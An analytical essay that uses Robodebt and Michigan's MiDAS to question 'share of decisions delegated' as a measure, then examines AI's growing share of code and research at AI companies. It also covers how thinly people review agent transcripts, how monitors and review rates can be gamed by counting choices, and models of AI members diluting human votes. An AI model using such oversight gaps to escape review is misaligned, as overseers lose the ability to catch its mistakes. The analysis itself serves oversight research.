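From its first pilots in 2015 until late 2019, the Australian government scheme popularly known as Robodebt used averaged tax records to demand repayment of welfare benefits. The software used no machine learning, only fixed rules that officials had approved, but it let the government cheaply pursue hundreds of thousands of people whose cases staff would never have opened. A jump in the number of debt notices is much more serious than a jump in unaccepted stock exchange orders, because a notice can cost its recipient thousands of dollars, while an unaccepted order usually costs other people nothing.

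### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink. From 2004 it compared the earnings that recipients declared with those their employers reported to the tax office. Glenn (2017) reported on the scheme in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about the federal government. He found that the comparison produced about 300,000 mismatches a year. Staff investigated only the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk of overpayment, because DHS did not have the resources to investigate the rest.

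| Period | Mismatches pursued | Who worked out the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Each year before July 2015 | About 20,000 | Staff, normally from payslips or payroll records |
| July 2015 to June 2016 | 100,000 | Staff, who averaged the tax data if the recipient did not respond fully |
| July 2016 to June 2017 (planned) | About 783,000 | Mostly software, which averaged in the same way |

According to the overview of the Royal Commission's final report, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff reviewed 20,000 files a year before Robodebt, and DHS sent 20,000 notifications a week after the full launch in September 2016. Accounts of Robodebt often describe this as a rise from 20,000 interventions a year to 20,000 a week, but the first figure is for files reviewed and the second is for notifications sent.

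The weekly rate also seems not to have lasted. GISWatch repeats it but gives a total of 230,000 letters from November 2016 to March 2017, an average of about 11,000 a week. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that DHS had paused the system in January to make improvements. The annual plan that Glenn cites averages about 15,000 interventions a week, or 39 times the old rate.

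### How averaging created debts

The online system turned a mismatch into a debt in five steps:

1. Software compared the earnings a recipient had declared for a past year with the tax office's figure.
2. If they differed, DHS sent a letter asking the recipient to go online and confirm or update the figure.
3. A recipient who disagreed had to supply earnings for each fortnight, sometimes from about five years earlier.
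4. If the recipient did not reply, accepted the annual total or left gaps, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment.
5. If the averaged earnings were high enough to reduce the benefit, the software calculated an overpayment. DHS then demanded the money, often with a 10% fee, and could send debt collectors after it.

The averaging was flawed because Australian law bases entitlement on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. In a simplified version of the rules, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and correctly receives $6,500. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her employer reports $26,000 for the whole year.

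The software spreads the $26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each. On that basis her benefit should have been $450 lower in every fortnight she claimed. The software therefore calculates a debt of $5,850, and the fee brings it to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

People who claim benefits often have uneven earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* gives the example of students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. Averaging could make a debt too small as well as too large, and DHS told Glenn it had not modelled how often either error occurred.

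Many people never had a real chance to correct the figures. DHS wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked. Others confirmed an accurate annual total without knowing that the software would average it. The DHS website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

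Glenn lists five complainants whose debts totalled $16,211. After reassessment the total fell to $1,210, and two of the five owed nothing. People who complain are not a representative sample, but these cases show how far a debt calculated from averaged income could be from the amount actually owed.

### What staff stopped deciding

Under the old process, a compliance officer checked the file and asked the recipient for payslips. If that did not settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to obtain payroll records from the employer. Guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried every possible way to find the actual earnings. The officer also considered whether the recipient had a reasonable excuse, which would rule out the 10% fee. Robodebt dropped the requests to employers and made averaging the default.

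Software therefore replaced some human decisions but added far more. At the old rate, staff would have reviewed 20,000 cases in 2016–17, so at most 2.6% of the 783,000 planned interventions could have replaced a review by staff. If the baseline is the previous year's 100,000 cases, the maximum is 13%.

The scheme initially targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. Staff had already reviewed about 60,000 files from those years, so at least 93% of the targets were cases that nobody had investigated. Without the scheme, DHS would probably have taken no action on nearly all of them, because the shortage of staff had unintentionally protected those people.

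The added cases were also likely to be weaker. Staff had always reviewed the highest-risk cases first, and Glenn thought that the remaining mismatches might include more that were not debts. The Royal Commission likewise concluded that the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money owed for those years.

In Agrawal and colleagues' model, an organization makes more decisions when the cost of each one falls. DHS's cost fell partly because recipients took over finding payslips and entering fortnightly earnings. The department did not have to count their time, or the harm from a false debt, when it estimated the scheme's savings. Added decisions can therefore matter a great deal to the people they affect even when the organization has little at stake.

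### The harm and the findings

The scheme raised an estimated $1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a Royal Commission. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, an official statement, refers to more than 500,000 victims but does not explain the count. Glenn describes a complaint from one woman, who wrote to the Minister for Social Services that she had lost her job because of the stress and had been having suicidal thoughts. DHS had demanded $4,386 from her and later cut the debt to $508.

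In 2019 the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful, and the next year the government reached a $1.2 billion settlement with its victims (The New Daily, 2023). Whiteford's *Debt by design* says the government paid back more than $1 billion to more than 400,000 people. Both sums are well above $752 million, so they probably include cancelled debts or compensation as well as refunds.

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and said the scheme needed no new legislation.

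In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled staff at the Department of Social Services who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. The other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. The Commission cleared the four other people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because it judged there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

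People therefore made the decision that caused most of the harm, which was to treat an average as proof of a debt. Software then applied it to far more cases than staff could have handled.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In the United States, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a similar system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. It compared claimants' records with employers' and could issue a fraud finding without any employee looking at the case. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years and reversed about 44,000 of them. About 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, but so were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part.

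These counts do not show how many of the cases staff would have pursued without MiDAS, and therefore how many decisions the software added. They do suggest what a cap on the software's share of findings could have achieved. Software made 64% of the findings. To lower that share to 50% without reducing the total, the agency would have had to pass about 8,800 cases to staff. If staff had still been wrong 44% of the time, false findings would have fallen by only about 3,600, to roughly 40,500.

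### Whether a cap would have caught Robodebt

A cap on the automated share of DHS's debt notices would probably not have limited Robodebt at all. In 2016, DHS sent debt notices of all kinds to 1,569,911 people, and only 126,571 of them, or 8%, received one from the online system. If staff handled all the others, a 50% cap would have allowed the system to send notices to more than 1.4 million people, over 11 times as many as it did.

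A cap on income mismatches alone would have been much stricter. If staff had continued to review 20,000 cases a year, software could have handled only another 20,000. But DHS could have raised that limit by having staff do the averaging, as they did in 2015–16. That year, people calculated the debts in all 100,000 cases, so the delegated share was zero even though the method was the same. A right to have a person make the decision would not have been enough to protect those recipients either.

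Cabinet's budget committee approved the scheme in March 2015. If we counted policies, that one human decision would have covered every debt that followed, and there would have been nothing to limit.

### Absolute volume as a warning sign

A rule based on the number of cases would have given a much earlier warning. Suppose it had required an independent review of any department's plan to more than double the yearly number of demands of a particular kind. The March 2015 proposal envisaged 866,857 reviews. Even spread over five years, that was more than eight times the old rate. The rule would have applied 18 months before the online system's full launch, and would also have covered the year when staff did the averaging by hand.

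More people can also be harmed even when the percentage stays the same. Under the online system, about 20% of the people DHS contacted turned out to have no debt after they explained the mismatch. Glenn objected to calling this an error rate and found it reassuring that the proportion was similar under the manual process. But 20% of 20,000 cases is 4,000 people a year who must account for old earnings although they owe nothing, and 20% of 783,000 is about 157,000. The percentage also leaves out people with false debts who never replied.

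Complaints and appeals were no better as an early warning. In the 2015 pilot, only about 40% of recipients contacted DHS after the first letter, and only 2% appealed, below the normal rate. Someone who has not received a letter, or does not understand how the debt arose, is unlikely to appeal.

A volume alarm, like a cap, needs to count a narrow category of decisions. The online system's 126,571 recipients added only about 9% to the number of people receiving debt notices from DHS for other reasons, and a rise that small in the department's total might not have worried anyone. The alarm would also go off in harmless cases, such as the surge in rebids in Australia's electricity market, so it is more useful for decisions that impose a debt or penalty than for decisions in general.

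Complaints can only prompt a review, and the review may fail. They led the Ombudsman to investigate in early 2017, early in the scheme. Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate on the information DHS had at the time. The system then resumed and continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law.

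The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. It also said that agencies that automate decisions should publish the rules their software follows and give people a clear way to seek review. If the agencies had published these rules, an outside expert could have seen that the software was averaging annual income and compared that with the law. The commission did not recommend a limit on the automated share of decisions or a threshold for volume.

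Glenn had also suggested that DHS test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had never replied. If staff had obtained payroll records for a few hundred randomly chosen cases, they could have estimated how often averaging went wrong. At the planned volume, errors in one case in ten would have affected about 78,000 people a year.

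## Code, research and human review inside AI companies

Checking a few hundred Robodebt notices could have exposed the scheme's error because one fixed rule produced them all. AI companies have a harder time checking the agents that now do much of their programming and research. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little help, and no fixed rule determines what they do. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026.

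Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to publish how much of their work AI does. Their figures count lines of code, tasks or hours instead of decisions, but like delegated shares, they measure AI's part of a total, and those totals are growing fast.

### Who writes Anthropic's code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Pistillo and colleagues put the share above 90% by November.

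Total output grew too. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. The table sets the 2024 level at 1 and shows how much code is left after subtracting Claude's.

| Total code per engineer | Claude's share | Claude's code | All other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021–2024) | Close to 0% | Close to 0 | About 1 |
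| 8 | 80% | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 90% | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 90% | 14.4 | 1.6 |

In spring 2026, engineers could have been merging up to 1.6 times as much code not written by Claude as before, even though Claude's share was over 80%. The rise in that share to 90% in November doesn't show whether the amount of other code fell. If total output was still eight times the old level, the other code had halved to 0.8 times the old level, but if output had doubled again to 16 times, the other code had not fallen.

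The last column also includes lines that people didn't write. Anthropic explains that its method misses some of Claude's lines, and that the remaining lines include files generated by ordinary programs. One employee said they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. If everyone at Anthropic had stopped writing code, AI and other software would have replaced the one unit that people used to write and added seven more, so only one line in eight would replace human work at its old volume. Most of the code is therefore additional, but a 90% share doesn't show whether people still write nearly as much as they did in 2024 or hardly anything.

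Claude's share also depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put it at 90% or more by including scripts and experiments, while the 80% figure covers only code merged for production.

Lines of code are an awkward unit for measuring delegation. Anthropic's engineers increasingly state a goal and leave Claude to work out how to reach it. An engineer who asks for a fix makes one decision, and Claude makes many smaller ones while writing it. If the engineer rejects the fix, none of those decisions appears in the merged code.

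### What the extra code is worth

Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. But some of the added code is useful. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, so without Claude it would probably never have been done.

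Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the eightfold figure in a 2026 note. The note gives his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. He describes people at METR generating a lot of code they would never have written by hand, such as code to diagram every dependency between a project's tasks, or to run a complete second statistical analysis for one quick check.

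Such code can inflate Claude's share. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, of which Claude wrote 640. Suppose also that 500 of Claude's lines are worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary ones, the range Kwa considers. Claude's share is 80% by line count but between 51% and 60% when lines are weighted by value.

Claude may also use more lines than a person to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. If that ratio applies to Claude, its 640 lines do what a person would have done in 350, and its share falls from 80% to 69%.

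Kwa nevertheless thinks the extra code implies real gains. His simplest model treats a researcher's output as the product of code and everything else, such as thinking and interpreting results:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β).

Here β is the fraction of time researchers spent on code before AI, which he sets at 0.5. If the amount of code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

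Kwa responds to the objection that more code may be of little use without more thinking. If so, researchers would have shifted their time away from code, and only an enormous increase in coding speed could have produced eight times as much code. In one version of the model, they code 23 times as fast and spend 17% of their time on it. The time they save goes into other work, and output still rises by a factor of 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend 95% of their time coding but do it only 4.2 times as fast, and output rises by a factor of 3.07.

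All of this assumes that researchers spend their time where it does the most good, but they may not, because writing code with AI can be fun. People are also poor judges of their own speed. The programmers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, his estimate of the gain falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Adjusting for wordier code as well lowers it to roughly 2. He doubts that wordiness explains most of the growth, because code per person rose to 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by spring, while newer models did not seem much wordier than older ones. His central estimate is that AI coding tools have raised researchers' output by a factor of about 2.5.

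A commenter on the forum copy of Kwa's note says their team can test more product ideas for less money, but finds good ones about as often as before. Anthropic also reports having far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

### Faster progress, but not eight times faster

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a Claude model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, questions both the claim and Anthropic's interpretation of it. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. The post's guess is that making staff about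 five times as fast would be enough, so a real fourfold gain would already come close to doubling progress.

A more basic objection, from a comment on the Redwood Research blog, is that the "fraction of work done by AIs" is a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. This is the growing denominator problem in AI companies.

How fast models improve is a better test of whether the added work has any effect, because merging more code doesn't automatically speed it up. METR examined that pace at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause,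 and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

That supports Kwa's view that the extra work includes real gains, but the gains are much smaller than both the growth in code and staff's own estimates. In informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, employees estimated that the newest internal model sped them up about 12 times. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

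Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help others go faster.

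### The research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic also publishes an index of how far AI has automated its research and development. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that goes from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The share of work counted as delegated depends on which levels count as delegation.

| Work counts as delegated if | Share in August 2026 |
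|---|---|
| AI does at least large parts of it under close human direction | Over 90% |
| AI completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises | 26% |
| AI does it with no person involved | 0% |

The middle row shows the work that Claude "leads", which was under 1% in February. A 50% cap would require large changes at Anthropic under the first definition and none under the other two.

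The index also depends on how much weight each task gets. Mint and Raj don't report the weights or whether new kinds of task entered the index between February and August, and both could greatly affect the result. Suppose researchers had 100 equally weighted tasks in February and Claude led one. If Claude then took the lead on 25 more, the index would rise to 26%. It would also rise to 26% if people kept the lead on the other 99 and Claude led 34 new tasks, because Claude would then lead 35 of 134. If the index counted only the original 100 tasks, it would be 26% in the first case and 1% in the second.

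Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk.

Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that important decisions, such as safety assessments, are increasingly passing to AI. The figure alone isn't enough to support that, because when Claude leads a task, a person still supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Their report also says people still set the broad direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

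An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much a measure of delegation depends on what is counted as a decision. The company asked AI agents to work on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On its scoring scale, 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring method, while the agents designed every experiment.

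The agents' share of decisions was 100% if each experiment counts as a decision, and zero if only the choice of research question does. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so Anthropic gained less from it than the score suggests.

### Agents' hours and people's hours

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the working time of the company's agents and research staff. In mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of the staff. The ratio had been below 1 before June. By November it was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

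If agents work r workdays for every human workday, they account for r/(1 + r) of all the hours. Their share was therefore below 50% before June, then 76% in August and 85% in November. If the staff worked the same hours throughout, the share rose only because agents added hours.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the count includes agents running in parallel and the subagents they start. A researcher who runs six agents for eight hours adds six agent workdays, even if five of them reach dead ends. If a faster model did the same work in half the time, the ratio would halve although the agents had done just as much.

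Whether waiting time is counted could also matter. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. For sessions like those, the total time from start to finish would be about five times the time the agent spent working.

OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including some who build infrastructure or manage projects. If a narrower definition counted only half of them, November's ratio would be 11.4 agent workdays per researcher workday.

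Use also varies widely between researchers. In August, the median researcher used over $600 of AI processing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while those at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. The average ratio may therefore describe a few heavy users better than it describes the typical researcher.

OpenAI's other data suggest that people still make many decisions. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, which probably gave people more results to judge.

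Agents have also replaced some human work. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. The colleagues who used to answer still work full days, so this change doesn't appear in the ratio of hours.

### How an AI company could meet a cap

Suppose a law capped Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code at 50%. In the spring figures, Claude produced 6.4 units and other sources produced 1.6, so Anthropic could comply by cutting Claude's output to 1.6. Total output would then fall 60%, from 8 units to 3.2. People who want AI development to slow down might welcome that, but the cap would apply to the 800 fixes as well as to a diagram nobody needed.

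Anthropic could comply more easily by merging another 4.8 units of automatically generated files, since code that ordinary programs generate counts among the lines not attributed to Claude. Claude's share would fall to exactly 50%, even though Claude's output would be the same and people would have written no more code.

A 50% cap on hours would allow one agent workday per human workday. At November's ratio, OpenAI would have to cut its agents' running time by 82%. If the cap applied only to the most capable models, some of the work would probably move to other models. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted experiments with a model called Astra to more secure systems. The computing power allocated to models of that class then fell by 59% in a week, but extra use of other models offset about 85% of the decline.

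Automated checks create another problem for a cap on decisions. Anthropic has a monitoring system check every action its agents take before the action goes ahead. If each check counts as a machine decision, a billion agent decisions become two billion, and the company could halve its count by switching off the monitor.

### Fifty transcripts a week

A separate system reviews transcripts of what Anthropic's agents have done. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two in every thousand for further automated review. That comes to roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones go to people.

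Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from the number of flags. If 100,000 flags represent one to two in every thousand transcripts, there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people read between one in a million and one in two million of them. The report's summary gives a more cautious figure of less than 0.01%.

Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents at work at any one time allows a rough check on the number of transcripts. That many agents would work about five million hours a week. If they produced 50 to 100 million transcripts, each would cover an average of three to six minutes of agent time, which is plausible if many record short jobs. If the average were an hour, there would be only about five million transcripts, and people would still read just one in 100,000.

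The review rate falls whenever agents do more and people read the same number:

| Transcripts per week | Flagged, at two per thousand | Read by people | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 100,000 | 50 | 0.0001% |
| 100 million | 200,000 | 50 | 0.00005% |
| 100 million | 200,000 | 100 | 0.0001% |

In the second row, the rate has halved, although no reviewer is doing less. To keep the rate constant, people would have to read twice as many transcripts each time activity doubled.

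People look at a larger share of agents' work than this, because engineers also supervise their own agents and correct them along the way, and the 50 don't include those checks. The figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's disclosures imply that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding transcripts for review, at least ten times Anthropic's rate, but the two companies may define a transcript or a review differently.

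Anthropic may also be able to review more than 50 cases a week. If each case took half an hour, 50 would take 25 hours, less than one full-time reviewer's week. Reading every flagged transcript at that speed would take 50,000 hours a week, or 1,250 full-time reviewers. Reading all 50 million transcripts would take 625,000 reviewers.

Review capacity matters most when many cases arrive at once. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to clear them. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency, but say this might not be enough.

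### Why the fall in review still matters

The review rate and the human share of code both fall because AI output increases the denominator. When Claude writes more code, people can still write as much as they did before. But more agent transcripts mean more actions that may need correcting, and people can't correct mistakes that nobody has noticed.

Suppose one transcript in a million contains a serious mistake, the automated system always ranks those transcripts highest, and reviewers can read 50 transcripts a week. At 50 million transcripts a week, they see all 50 serious mistakes. If the volume doubles, they miss 50 of the 100, even though they work as hard and as well as before.

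The rate matters much less for estimating how common mistakes are. If people read 50 randomly chosen transcripts and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all transcripts contain one, whether the total is 50 million or 100 million. To show that the figure is below one in a thousand, they would need to read about 3,000 transcripts without finding a mistake, again almost regardless of the total. Anthropic's 50 are the highest-priority cases, not a random sample, so they are better suited to finding individual problems than to estimating how many there are.

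The review rate can also fall because of how work is counted. If an agent starts splitting each job among ten subagents, it may produce ten transcripts instead of one. If people kept reviewing the same number of transcripts, the rate would fall by 90% even if the agents did nothing new. A regulator would need a stable unit, such as completed jobs or changes to important systems, before treating a fall as a loss of oversight.

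Code review has the same problem on a smaller scale. If engineers read every line their colleagues merged in 2024 and read the same number of lines today, they now read one line in eight. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before anyone can merge them. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It can reduce the mistakes that reach users, but it doesn't increase the amount of code people read.

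### Are all human–AI proportions bloated?

Pistillo and colleagues claim that any human–AI proportion will now probably be "bloated". Their example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce a solution that a computer could verify. The agents generated text that would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time.

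One such project could greatly distort OpenAI's own ratio of agent to human workdays. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked 880,000 hours, or 110,000 eight-hour workdays. A hypothetical research organization of 1,000 people works 5,000 days in a week, and at August's ratio of 3.1, its agents would normally work 15,500. Adding the project in the same week would raise the ratio to about 25 and the agents' share of hours from 76% to 96%, even though none of the other work would have moved between people and agents.

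The objection holds for proportions whose total grows with the amount of work agents do, but not for every proportion. Pistillo and colleagues themselves highlight the finding that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity. That is also a human–AI proportion, and it remains informative for some purposes because it compares how much people check with how much may need checking. In a test that plants known flaws and measures the share that reviewers miss, the tester sets the total, so extra agent activity can't inflate it.

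A fixed list of task categories would also keep the total from growing. If a company reported the number of categories, out of 100, in which AI takes the lead, putting 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem would barely change the figure. Pistillo and colleagues recommend reporting automation for each category separately, because an average can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. The company would report 26% whether AI led two or three tasks in every line or all ten tasks in two lines and six tasks elsewhere.

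## Whether added decisions take influence from people

A company may put 10,000 AI agents to work on a mathematical problem without taking any work from its staff. A shop's managers may set as many list prices as before while its software quotes a million new ones. In both cases, the share of decisions delegated to AI rises. Whether that rise matters depends on whether people can lose influence while still making every decision they used to make.

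### The case that nobody loses anything

*Human empowerment in an AI society*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines disempowerment as humans, or values they endorse, losing causal influence over decisions, infrastructure and the direction of the systems they live in. Before the software arrived, nobody decided whether to change a battery's offer price at 3:05 p.m. or whether to leave up a video that no one had reported, so people had no influence over those decisions to lose.

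Added decisions can increase a person's influence. Benjamin Boudreaux of the policy research organization RAND helped develop a model of how AI erodes human agency. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he says that his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, and that he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could make. An AI tool makes thousands of small choices while building an app, and each one would raise his delegated share. Under a 50% cap, he would have to make as many choices as the tool, and he would probably give up on the app.

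The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly objects that measures of AI adoption often fail to separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost power in any important sense. The post contrasts an artist who can realize a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator, whom it likens to a curator. Suppose each makes ten choices and software makes the other 990. The delegated share is 99% for both, but only the artist can predict what the ten choices will do. Counting human decisions can be just as misleading because, as the post observes, a remote control for the universe gives little power to someone who doesn't know what the buttons do.

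Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the danger of delegation depend on whether people come to rely on AI systems and lose practical ways to contest or replace them. A rise in the share of decisions made by AI does not show that either has happened.

This is a strong argument against counting every added decision as a loss of human influence. But a person's influence also depends on how other decisions affect their own, which the argument leaves out.

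### The human decision behind a uniform rule

When a manager prices a box of cereal at $4.99, that decision determines what every shopper pays. If software then quotes each shopper a separate price, the manager has lost no case-by-case decisions, but the $4.99 price may no longer determine what anyone pays. Likewise, a weekly rota no longer determines when people work if software can move any shift in it. This is hidden displacement, because a log of a million quotes would list a million added decisions and at most one displaced decision, even though that one used to cover all million cases.

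One way to test whether added decisions take influence from people is to change the human decision and see whether the outcomes change. The grocer's software may adjust list prices by up to 10%, so if a manager raises a list price from $5 to $6, the range that shoppers might pay moves from $4.50–$5.50 to $5.40–$6.60. The manager still largely controls the price. When ZipRecruiter's model set personalized prices, managers had no list price to change, so they could influence what a customer paid only through the model's objective and limits. Software calculates every individual price in both cases, so the delegated share can't distinguish them.

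The argument works only where someone had already decided the matter. A manager chose the price of $4.99, but perhaps nobody chose to charge it in every store, since DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspected that inertia explains much uniform pricing. Posts that stayed up because nobody complained are an even weaker example. Robodebt is too, because staff had never decided to leave most of its victims alone.

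Displacement can also be hard to see when people keep approving each decision. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few companies and models will probably dominate AI agents, at least at first. Those few models may then in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. Suppose three suppliers provide pricing software to 1,000 shops, and each shop's manager approves whatever prices it recommends. Each shop can report that a person made every decision, although three programs now set prices that 1,000 managers used to set independently. The paper adds that voters can remove a president who takes too many risks but may have no comparable check on these systems.

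### Votes that dilute other votes

People can also keep their decisions while those decisions lose influence. Moon and Boudreaux model this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups combine their members' preferences. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. The model tracks the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them.

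Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI can reduce human agency:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part in deciding.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power and change which groups are decisive.
- **AI agenda control:** AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

Disenfranchisement requires someone to lose a seat, but people can also lose influence when a committee adds members. Suppose a committee of five people decides by majority, so any three of them can settle a question. If four AI members join, a majority is five out of nine. Three people can no longer settle a question, but all five together still can. If six AI members join instead, a majority is six out of eleven, so the six AIs can settle a question by themselves, while the five people need at least one AI to vote with them.

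| Committee | AI share of votes | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | Made up only of people | Made up only of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 0% | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 people, 4 AIs | 44% | 5 | 126 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 people, 5 AIs | 50% | 6 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 people, 6 AIs | 55% | 6 | 462 | 0 | 1 |

Nobody has left the committee, and each person still votes on every question. A count of human votes would show no change.

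How much influence the people lose also depends on whether the AIs vote alike. Suppose the five people all vote the same way and each of the six AIs sides with them half the time. If the AIs vote independently, the people lose only when all six oppose them, or one time in 64. If all six run the same model and always vote together, the people lose half the time, even though the AIs still have 55% of the votes.

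Moon and Boudreaux describe the end state of this erosion as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. But a committee with a human dictator also has only one minimal coalition, as does one that requires unanimity, so the number of coalitions means little unless we also know who belongs to them.

### An AI on a real board

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, has tried something like this on a small scale. According to its *Board of Directors and its Committees*, the fund elected an AI system called SKAI to its board on 26 September 2025, and the board also had seven human members at the end of the year. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent member with voting rights.

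The board decides by simple majority. If that means a majority of all members, having SKAI as an eighth member raises the number of votes needed from four to five, so four of the seven people cannot settle a question alone.

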